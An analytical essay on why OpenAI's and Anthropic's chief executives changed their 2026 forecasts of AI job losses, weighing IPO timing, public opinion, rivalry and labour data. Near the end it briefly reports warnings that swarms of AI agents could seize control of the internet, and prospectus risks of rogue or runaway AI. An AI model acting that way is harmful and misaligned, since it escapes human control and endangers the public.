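Surveys also suggest that most employers were not looking to cut staff. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), the consultancy KPMG found in March that only 9% of chief executives of large American companies planned to cut staff that year because of AI, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring and 36% expected no change. Executives have reasons to sound considerate of their employees, so the true share planning cuts may be higher. But a company selling to these executives would do better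 to promise more output than fewer staff, as Amodei did when speaking to financial executives on 5 May.

Autor's suggestion therefore fits Amodei's setting well, but it doesn't explain why he changed his message when he did, since Anthropic had thrived while he was warning of mass job losses.

### What the evidence had shown by May

Autor's other suggestion was that AI leaders had noticed that the labour market was "genuinely not changing (i.e., imploding) as rapidly as they expected". This is the only one of the explanations in which Altman and Amodei changed their forecasts as well as what they said in public.

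Bindley supported it with a survey by EY-Parthenon, the strategy consultancy of the accounting firm EY. She wrote that the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to bring "significant reductions in head count" had fallen from around 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The share did fall, but her account makes the decline look larger and more recent than it was.

In January 2026, EY's *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (2026) reported that the share expecting AI investment to reduce headcount fell from 46% to 24% between January and December 2025. The 20% comes from a different question in EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), which asked 1,200 chief executives how AI would change their workforce strategy over the next three years and let them choose up to two of seven answers. One in five chose "reducing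 hiring in certain roles". That figure would not include an executive who expected to cut hiring but thought retraining and redesigning jobs were more important. A company can also hire less without dismissing anyone, or dismiss people while hiring others.

The finding became more dramatic as others repeated it. EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026), the press release for the May survey, left out "in certain roles" and compared the 20% directly with the earlier 46%. Bindley's version was about headcount. PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, a summary of her article, changed this to "major job losses". The newsletter Tech Brew avoided the problem by using the December figure of 24%.

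Most of the change had happened by December 2025, according to EY's more comparable figures. EY published them on 20 January, the same month Amodei published his long, gloomy essay. If executives' expectations had persuaded him, one might expect him to have softened his tone then.

Other reassuring evidence was available well before May. In February, Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal column in which Greg Ip argued that evidence of AI destroying jobs was missing and that employment in software, a supposedly vulnerable field, was at a record high. About two weeks before Altman spoke, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein noted that unemployment had been 4.3% in March, slightly lower than in March 2020 (Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*).

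The lack of a turning point in May does not rule out an honest change of mind. Someone who expects large job losses within a few years of ChatGPT's release should become a little less confident with each month that passes without them, and may not say so until an interviewer asks. But new data would more easily justify optimism about total employment than about entry-level jobs, where the evidence was getting worse.

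Altman and Amodei may have been persuaded more by a new argument than by new data. Klein's column was largely about the work of Imas, one of the economists Amodei had credited on 5 May. Imas argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things whose human element matters to them. For example, there are more baristas than ever, even though machines that make good coffee at home are everywhere. Altman's conclusion in Sydney about human contact was very similar. There is no evidence that he had read Imas or Klein, but the idea was circulating, and he and Amodei both used arguments of this kind within three weeks.

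They may also have learned how slowly companies change. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in 2025 that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States. Bindley reported that by July 2026 Ford had hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of work it had automated. Altman gave slow adoption as one reason jobs had survived, and examples like Ford's support him.

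A study by the financial-technology company Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs is weaker support. It found that the companies investing most in AI had increased employment by roughly 10% more than similar companies that had not adopted it. Altman similarly said on CNBC, soon after the Sydney event, that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were "also the ones hiring the most". But a company with growing sales can afford both more AI and more people, and it would be hard to find a comparison group that differed only in its use of AI.

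### Two companies at odds

All these explanations assume that OpenAI and Anthropic both became more hopeful. On 27 May Axios reported almost the opposite, describing the two companies as "trading in hype and doom". It contrasted Altman's remarks with a speech that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah gave at the Vatican the day before Altman spoke. If Axios was right, the companies did not both become more hopeful, and Altman may have been trying to distinguish OpenAI from its main rival.

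Altman's jibe in Sydney at other AI companies is some evidence that rivalry influenced his change of tone, and Lehane's complaint about irresponsible talk had much the same target. Altman's public disagreement with Amodei was also nearly a year old. Rivalry explains Altman's optimism quite well, but not why Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May.

Olah's speech contrasts less with Altman's remarks than the Axios article suggests. In the full text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah raised the "real possibility" of large-scale displacement while discussing duties to the global poor. If it happened, he said, supporting the people affected would be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He added that a handful of wealthy countries were developing AI and the world had no mechanism for sharing the gains with everyone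 else, which he considered an even harder problem and one that most discussion missed. He did not estimate what share of jobs would be lost or when, and "real possibility" is not much stronger than Altman's admission that the risk "still may" come true.

Olah's role and audience also differed from those of the two chief executives. He leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models, and he spoke at the presentation of a papal document about protecting human beings in the age of AI. Such an audience expects to hear about dangers, whereas the bankers at Amodei's briefing had come to buy software.

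Even so, the speech fits poorly with the IPO explanation. Anthropic published the full text on its own website, so it was not trying to hide the warning. Olah also said in the speech that every leading AI company, including his own, worked under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and he named the pressure to stay commercially viable as one of them. He did not mention IPOs or forecasts about jobs, but he agreed with the critics' general point that outsiders should not rely on the good intentions of people in his industry.

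By 30 June Axios was describing a shared softening, and it grouped Amodei with Altman and several technology investors, including Marc Andreessen and Chamath Palihapitiya, as people arguing against predictions of mass job loss. Amodei had not changed his position in the five weeks between the two articles, but they drew on different remarks. The May article used Olah's speech and Amodei's older warnings to represent Anthropic, and left out what Amodei had said on 5 May, while the June article used his more recent argument that cheaper AI could create demand for workers. Together, the articles suggest that both chief executives sounded more hopeful than Amodei had in 2025, and that OpenAI was still clearly the more optimistic company.

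The June article gave the public's dislike of AI as much weight as the IPOs in explaining the change. It also quoted Mark Pincus, who thought that people building AI were "so close to it" that they lost perspective, which would make the original warnings an honest mistake. The philosopher Carissa Véliz was more suspicious. She said that technology executives who predict AI everywhere are trying to make people act in ways that make their predictions come true. Her argument would apply to hopeful forecasts as much as to frightening ones.

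### Executives with no IPO ahead

Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon all went public decades ago. If their executives changed their message at about the same time as Altman and Amodei, something other than an approaching IPO was probably involved.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is the clearest case. In 2024 he called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Early in 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. In June, however, he told The Verge that he had said "tasks", not jobs, and that automating parts of a role did not necessarily eliminate the role. He had indeed said "tasks", but few people who heard the earlier prediction would have found it reassuring.

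His colleague Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote a blog post in response to the graduating students who had booed mentions of AI. He told them that they were well equipped to adapt and admitted that people would "insist on having a say" in how others used the technology. The post is direct evidence, at least for Microsoft, that an executive was responding to public anger.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, changed his tone earlier. In 2025 he said AI would reduce the company's headcount in the coming years, but by February 2026 he was talking on CNBC about AI's potential to create jobs. Bindley reported that Amazon attributed its later layoffs of 16,000 people to reducing management layers and reviving its culture, not to AI.

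Some of the other examples show little change. The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* prominently featured Bezos, who said in Paris in June that AI would lead to "a labour shortage", but according to Bindley he had a history of predicting that AI would create jobs. Gizmodo included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because he had once said that the industry's job was to make technology "such that nobody has to program" and later warned that frightening people away from software engineering would cause a shortage of engineers. His earlier remark was that everybody would become a programmer, which is a prediction about how people will use computers and only indirectly about jobs.

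Suleyman and Jassy are therefore better evidence than the long lists of executives in these articles. Neither had an IPO to prepare for, yet both moved from talk of replacing workers to gentler language, which makes a shared cause more likely. Jassy changed his tone three months before Altman did, so he cannot have been copying him.

The IPO explanation could extend to Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which would all benefit if the offerings went well. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Nvidia has put money into both. But it seems a stretch that Jassy would alter what he said about Amazon's own workforce in February to help another company sell shares in the autumn. The three companies also have their own share prices to protect, but this was equally true when Suleyman and Jassy were making their warnings, so it cannot by itself explain the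 change. The IPOs may still have given Altman and Amodei an additional reason to soften their tone, but nobody has shown that they softened it more than executives who lacked that reason.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations can be true together. An unpopular company may face stricter laws and have more trouble building data centres, which would hurt its business and worry potential investors. An IPO makes these problems more urgent. Good evidence about jobs can also make a convenient message easier to believe, so an executive may be sincere and still have timed the message carefully.

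Wildeford's question about whether the forecasts had changed is the most useful one for telling these explanations apart, and internal documents would be the best evidence. If OpenAI's private estimates of job losses fell before May, new evidence or new arguments probably changed Altman's mind. If the estimates stayed the same while his speeches became more cheerful, he was managing somebody's reaction, and emails or briefing notes might show whether he was thinking of voters, customers or investors.

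OpenAI's spending is weaker evidence of what it expects. Shortly before the Sydney event, the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, announced $250 million for grants and other work to help people through disruption caused by AI. This suggests that OpenAI still expected some harm, since it would have had less reason to fund such work if it thought the danger had passed. But a company that wanted public goodwill would also have reason to set up such a fund.

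Comparing what Altman says to different audiences could also help distinguish between the explanations. A chief executive worried about public opinion should be most reassuring on television and in front of politicians, while one worried about sales should be most reassuring to customers. One who has changed his forecast should give roughly the same forecast everywhere. Both of the May events were for business audiences, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. But Altman made similar remarks on CNBC, so he was not optimistic only in front of a bank's customers.

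The two men's statements after the IPOs could help show whether they changed their tone because of investors or public opinion. If either man returned to specific warnings soon after his company's IPO, while AI was still as unpopular and the jobs data had not worsened, investors would be the more likely reason for his earlier restraint.

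## What both men said and their companies filed from June to December 2026

Amodei published a new warning about jobs in June 2026, about ten days after Anthropic took its first formal step towards an IPO. Altman stayed hopeful, although OpenAI's listing turned out to be further away. This is roughly the opposite of what the IPO explanation predicts, since Amodei, whose company was closer to selling shares, should have been the more reassuring.

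| 2026 | Amodei and Anthropic | Altman and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits a draft S-1 | Altman tells CNBC that worries about AI's cost are fair |
| About 8 June | | OpenAI announces its own submission but warns that a listing "may be a while" |
| About 11 June | Amodei writes of a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, and Anthropic publishes a plan for unemployment | |
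| 24 July | Fortune writes that Amodei has "reescalated" | |
| August | | Altman blames economic "inertia" on David Senra's podcast |
| September | Amodei warns about swarms of AI agents | Lawyers are working on OpenAI's listing |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | OpenAI has yet to list |

### The race to file

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted its draft, which gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. It did not state a price or number of shares. The company made the announcement under Rule 135, which lets a business disclose a planned offering if it reveals very few details.

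A week earlier OpenAI had looked likely to list first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "potentially leapfrogging" OpenAI and said it could list by the autumn. Garfinkle (2026) was more cautious, writing in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* that the race was only beginning.

The change in which company seemed closer to an IPO helps in judging the two men's motives. OpenAI seemed closer when Altman spoke in Sydney on 26 May, and he was the more reassuring of the two, as the IPO explanation predicts. If that explanation is right, Amodei should have been the more reassuring one from June onwards.

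Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors in the last week of May, at a valuation of $965 billion. This round is a possible financial motive for Amodei's hopeful remarks on 5 May, and it was closer to them in time than the IPO. But private investors had backed Anthropic throughout his bleakest forecasts, so it is hard to see why this round would have required a gentler message.

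Altman appeared on CNBC a few hours after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes him calling companies' concern about the cost of AI "the most fair criticism of AI so far". This was a frank admission from someone about to announce his own company's IPO filing, and it may also have hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, because companies are Anthropic's biggest customers. Around the same time, he told CNBC that the heaviest users of AI were hiring the most. Together, the two remarks describe a product that companies find expensive and do not use to shrink their workforce, a discouraging picture for investors who hoped AI would replace salaries.

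### Amodei's June essay

About ten days after the submission, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmakers were moving far too slowly for the technology. Most of the essay is about safety testing, medical research, civil liberties and geopolitics. In the economics section, he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. He thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI imitates human thinking so broadly.

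Amodei argued that governments usually hesitate to tax and redistribute because they may damage fragile growth. He suspected that powerful AI would make growth fast and robust, since it could speed up science, business and the development of better AI. But the same abilities would also make it a substitute for human workers. The economy could then get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where the main problem would be sharing the gains. If he is right, redistribution will become more necessary and less likely to damage growth.

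The essay suggests that he had not abandoned his warnings in May. On 5 May he had used the Jevons paradox to explain how jobs might expand, then added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. In a footnote to the June essay, he made that caveat his main point, writing that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. He cited no new evidence about employment for the shift and referred readers to his January essay for the reasoning.

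He was still less gloomy than in January, when he said he would "bet pretty strongly" against the usual recovery. That presumably meant he thought a recovery less likely than not, whereas a "decent possibility" of enduring job loss could mean a one-in-five chance. The June essay also has no figure for entry-level white-collar jobs, no unemployment rate and no deadline. But it is darker in one respect than his 2025 warning to Axios. Unemployment of 20% could last a few terrible years and then fall, whereas "enduring" job loss would leave many people out of work long after the initial shock.

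Amodei denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He said he had warned about jobs to give governments and businesses the best chance to adapt. He also said Anthropic tried to help customers find new sources of revenue for their existing workforce, rather than focusing on cutting costs.

He also expected AI to create opportunities, and mentioned teams of a few people building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is an odd example to offer as reassurance. If ten people can run a $300 million-revenue business that would once have needed a thousand, the founders do very well but there is little work for anyone else. To make up the difference in jobs, many more such businesses would have to appear, or their customers would have to spend the savings on things that other people make.

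Near the end, Amodei addressed the popular view in his industry that AI had a public-relations problem and needed "better marketing". He wrote, "I reject this framing completely." He argued that people were worried because the risks were real, not because chief executives had been insufficiently "Panglossian", or blindly optimistic. He named nobody, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI had recently said the company needed to explain better why AI would be good for people.

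Amodei's response to public hostility is evidence against the idea that it explains his tone. He called it a "remarkable public backlash" and responded by repeating his warning about the danger and asking for regulation. He also thought opposition to data centres was largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties. If he was right, Anthropic's existing promise to pay for higher electricity prices would not be enough to end that opposition.

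### Anthropic's plan for unemployment

With the essay, Amodei announced a policy framework on job displacement that Anthropic intended to support with substantial funding. The framework sorts possible government responses by how bad unemployment becomes (Anthropic, 2026).

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
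| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have exhausted them, rules that slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possible new taxes on capital or AI use, more public spending on work such as care |

The second tier matches the low end of the unemployment range that Axios attributed to Amodei in 2025. The third exceeds the high end if the peaks include the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. Anthropic did not assign a probability or a date to any of the tiers, so the framework is not a forecast. But Anthropic took seriously the possibility of outcomes at least as bad as those Amodei had described. Unemployment was 4.2% that June, and a rise to 10% would put nearly ten million more Americans out of work.

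Wage insurance is one of the milder measures. If a paralegal who earned $60,000 loses that job and can find only one that pays $45,000, the government makes up some or all of the $15,000 difference for a limited time. This is meant to give the paralegal a reason to accept the new job and start learning it. Anthropic cites an American study in which the scheme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but acknowledges that the results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Amodei had already supported some wage protection on stage with Jamie Dimon, so this part of his position did not change between May and June.

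The investment accounts would give people a share in the growth that AI produces, partly through stock in AI companies. They could do little for anyone who loses a job soon, because $5,000 earning 7% a year takes about ten years to double, and even $10,000 would replace little of a salary. Anthropic accepts this and argues that the accounts need to start early because they grow slowly.

Anthropic notes in the framework's first sentence that entry-level workers in exposed occupations have already seen weaker employment growth. But the framework's main trigger is the unemployment rate, which does not rise when graduates take jobs in shops or give up looking for work. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and workforce participation, but the unemployment thresholds could leave the group Amodei was most worried about waiting a long time for help.

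Some of the proposals would be expensive for Anthropic's future shareholders. At around 10% unemployment, the company would support regulations and incentives to control how quickly businesses displace workers, as long as they applied equally to all firms. Such rules would presumably reduce sales of Claude. In his essay, Amodei suggested paying for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, which investors pay when they sell shares at a profit. A chief executive who cared only about a successful IPO probably wouldn't have volunteered either idea.

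But Anthropic had also become more cautious about taxes. In 2025 Amodei had proposed a token tax of perhaps 3%. The framework lists a levy on AI use, with no rate, as one of several candidates for the most extreme tier, and the company says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that situation. Someone who believes the IPO affected Anthropic's message could reasonably point to this change, since a possible tax in a distant emergency would worry investors much less than a 3% tax now. A more innocent explanation is that a company publishing a detailed plan has to be more careful than an interviewee suggesting an idea.

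### Fortune's second look

Two months after its headline about Altman and Amodei "walking back" their warnings, Fortune described Amodei differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, wrote on 24 July that Amodei had "moderated somewhat" in May and then "reescalated" in June. This describes his record more fairly than the claim that he had admitted he was wrong. The article does not mention the IPO, although Anthropic had submitted its draft S-1 by then and Amodei's return to a gloomier message needed explaining as much as his earlier softening.

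Lichtenberg wrote mainly about an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far and predicted that it would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. He attributed this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. He could not find an occupation in the Labor Department's database in which Claude handled every task, and he said complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

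Lichtenberg thought this undermined the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast. It makes the forecast less likely but does not directly contradict it. McCrory's prediction runs only to July 2027 and Amodei's original forecast runs to May 2030, so if McCrory is right, all of the damage Amodei predicted would have to come in roughly the last three years. McCrory also admitted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had weakened, and Amodei had expected trouble there first.

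Fortune presented the disagreement between the chief executive and the economist as an embarrassment for Anthropic, which it described as "publicly straddling two positions". If the two men had planned for one to warn politicians while the other reassured investors, as a suspicious reader could think, the plan served the company poorly.

The wider debate was also moving toward Amodei's view. In July almost 200 economists issued their own warning about AI and jobs. Economists as a group have no AI company to take public and no product to advertise, so those motives can't explain their concern. Their warning made the view in Amodei's June essay look much less eccentric, though it does not show that the job losses will come.

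### Altman's case for inertia

In a post reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*, Altman went further than he had in Sydney. He wrote that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far, and added, "This is not what I expected." He must have written the post after 5 May, because the article mentions Amodei's argument about productivity, but it is harder to tell whether he wrote it before or after the companies' filings.

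In Sydney he had said only that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he expected. A net gain is a stronger claim and is difficult to check, because one would have to count the people who build data centres, work for AI companies or serve customers attracted by lower prices, then subtract everyone whom employers dismissed or never hired because of AI. The Decoder pointed out that studies had found no significant effect on the labour market overall, which is consistent with either a small gain or a small loss. Goldman Sachs had estimated a loss of about 16,000 jobs a month. Altman was therefore more confident than the evidence justified when he said he was "pretty sure".

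The words "so far" limit the claim to the past, as "by now" had in Sydney. The Decoder opened by reporting that Altman thought AI "could create more jobs than it eliminates", which makes it a claim about the future. AI could easily have added jobs while companies built data centres and experimented, and still remove jobs once the building slows down and the experiments work.

In August, on a podcast with David Senra, Altman blamed "inertia" in the economy for the slow pace of change and criticised talk of 50% of jobs vanishing. If he meant Amodei's forecast, he again overstated its scope. He had made the same argument at the Hard Fork recording in June 2025.

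Inertia may only delay job losses, as Amodei had argued in January, so it is also a less comforting explanation than the one Altman drew from his experiment with AI-written messages. The two men may have disagreed more about how long companies would take to use AI than about what it would eventually do.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. In the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

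Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, found job displacement listed alongside catastrophic harm and rogue agents as something that might become a cost to Anthropic. This is normal for a prospectus, which is meant to tell buyers how they could lose money. Unemployment matters in such a document if it hurts the company, for example through a new tax, a stricter law or a boycott, but an aspiring analyst's failure to find a first job would not in itself cost shareholders anything.

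Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He relies on a register of AI harms that he helped create, so he has an interest in the proposal. But one of the gaps he found, which is relevant to junior staff, is that the prospectus does not mention deskilling, in which people lose abilities, or never develop them, because they rely on AI.

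Other journalists paid more attention to the catastrophic risks than to jobs. Mills did not include job losses among the most striking warnings. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), the closest match to Amodei's "hyper-inequality" is a warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The optimistic half of his June argument is easier to find, as the company told investors that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialisation or electricity (quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, Hutchinson, 2026). Amodei had argued in June that the abilities behind such growth would also let AI replace workers.

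Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would name public antipathy towards AI and data centres as a key risk. Gizmodo found no comparable warning in SpaceX's prospectus, although SpaceX had also counted on AI for much of its future revenue. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to worry about opposition to data centres. Mills put its computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so it could lose a lot of money if public anger led to laws that restricted its products.

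The prospectus also supports one part of the explanation that an IPO could influence what a chief executive says. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so the company recognised that speaking frankly carried a legal risk. It could have reduced that risk by asking Amodei to say less, but he published his June essay and the company disclosed the risk.

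Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less impressed by the company's candour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company and was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned the risk to human existence only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage that Hutchinson quotes does begin "Concerns have been raised", as if Anthropic were reporting other people's fears, although it adds that some of those people work there. Mowshowitz was writing about extinction, not jobs, but his criticism illustrates how a company can list many risks and still reassure its readers.

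Mowshowitz also thought the core of the business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. McCrory had conceded that if AI began to automate innovation in this way, standard economic models allowed for something like the upheaval Amodei feared, though he did not expect it soon. If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly, McCrory's employer was trying to build the kind of AI that McCrory had said could cause such upheaval, which makes his reassurance in July look weaker.

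A company willing to mention extinction could still have reason to avoid mentioning unemployment, because investors may find unemployment harder to ignore. They can't sensibly adjust a share price for human extinction, since no shareholders would be left to benefit. Mass unemployment would leave the stock market running and voters furious, so investors would have to think about taxes and regulation.

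Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's listing, but OpenAI had probably not published a prospectus by October. Journalists who compared Anthropic's risk factors with those of other companies that month used SpaceX, Meta and the quantum-computing firm Quantinuum, although a prospectus from OpenAI would have been a much more obvious choice. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and OpenAI had still not listed by early December.

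### Amodei's record against the prediction

If the IPO explanation is right, Amodei would give no dated forecast of large job losses before the sale. Strictly speaking, he gave none in June. His essay left out the 50% figure and the one-to-five-year deadline, which had made his 2025 warning memorable. A supporter of the IPO explanation can say that he kept the general concern, which was good for his reputation, and dropped the parts that made headlines.

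The direction of the change is harder to explain. Amodei sounded more worried in June than on 5 May, although the IPO had moved from a rumour to a submission. The essay covered many other subjects, so he could have left out jobs or repeated his hopeful argument about the remaining 10%. Instead, he wrote that job loss might be lasting and built into the technology.

Securities law did not force him to be frank or to stay quiet. Rule 163A, the exemption for early statements, covered what Anthropic said until 26 September, including the essay, which came out more than three months before that date. After that, lawyers would have had good reason to limit what he said, so any silence about jobs in the final weeks would be weak evidence of what he believed.

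He continued to raise frightening subjects as the sale approached. In September, according to Ortutay, he warned that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. This warning was not about employment, so it does not directly test whether he was holding back on jobs. But it would be strange for him to keep quiet about unemployment to calm investors while giving them a warning like this.

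The other explanations for his hopeful tone in May do not fit June much better. Anthropic was still in dispute with the Pentagon, so its political troubles continued, and polls had not improved. The labour market had not suddenly worsened either, so new jobs data is unlikely to have changed his mind twice in six weeks.

But the audience had changed. On 5 May Amodei was speaking to financial executives whom Anthropic hoped to sell AI agents to, and he described how AI could help their employees do more. In June he was writing for policymakers and described a problem that needed new policy. Both messages could be sincere, since he also told the executives about the risk of disruption and the policymakers about the new opportunities. But the difference in emphasis suggests that ordinary salesmanship influenced him more than the approaching IPO did. If the IPO had been the main influence, he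 should have been careful in both places, because investors can read an essay as easily as watch a livestream.

His behaviour after the sale can't yet add much. By 5 December Anthropic had been a listed company for only 16 days.

### Altman's record against the prediction

Altman issued no new warning of mass job losses in his best-known remarks of the summer, as the IPO explanation predicts. But he would probably have sounded much the same without an IPO. He had been arguing against Amodei's figure since June 2025 and was still using the word "inertia" to do so in August 2026.

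Altman had less need than Amodei to reassure investors after OpenAI said in June that it might not go public for a while. He could have returned to his tone of March, when he predicted a "painful adjustment", but he remained the more optimistic of the two. This suggests that his optimism did not depend on an imminent listing.

His comments about money also suggest that he was not choosing his words to please investors. On 26 May he asked where the revenue was, and on 1 June he accepted that customers had a fair complaint about cost. Those are awkward subjects for a company that wants a valuation of $1 trillion. Revenue and cost affect a share price much more directly than a forecast about entry-level jobs, so he would probably have been more careful about them if he had been trying to please investors.

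Rivalry with Anthropic explains more of what he said. His remark in Sydney about other AI companies, his comment on AI's cost on the day Anthropic filed and his criticism of the 50% figure in August all set OpenAI somewhat apart from its main competitor. The rivalry was partly connected to the IPOs, since the two companies would be competing for many of the same investors. But it can't explain why he was "pretty sure" that AI had created jobs. Either his beliefs about the economy had changed or he generally wanted to sound encouraging, and his public statements do not show which.
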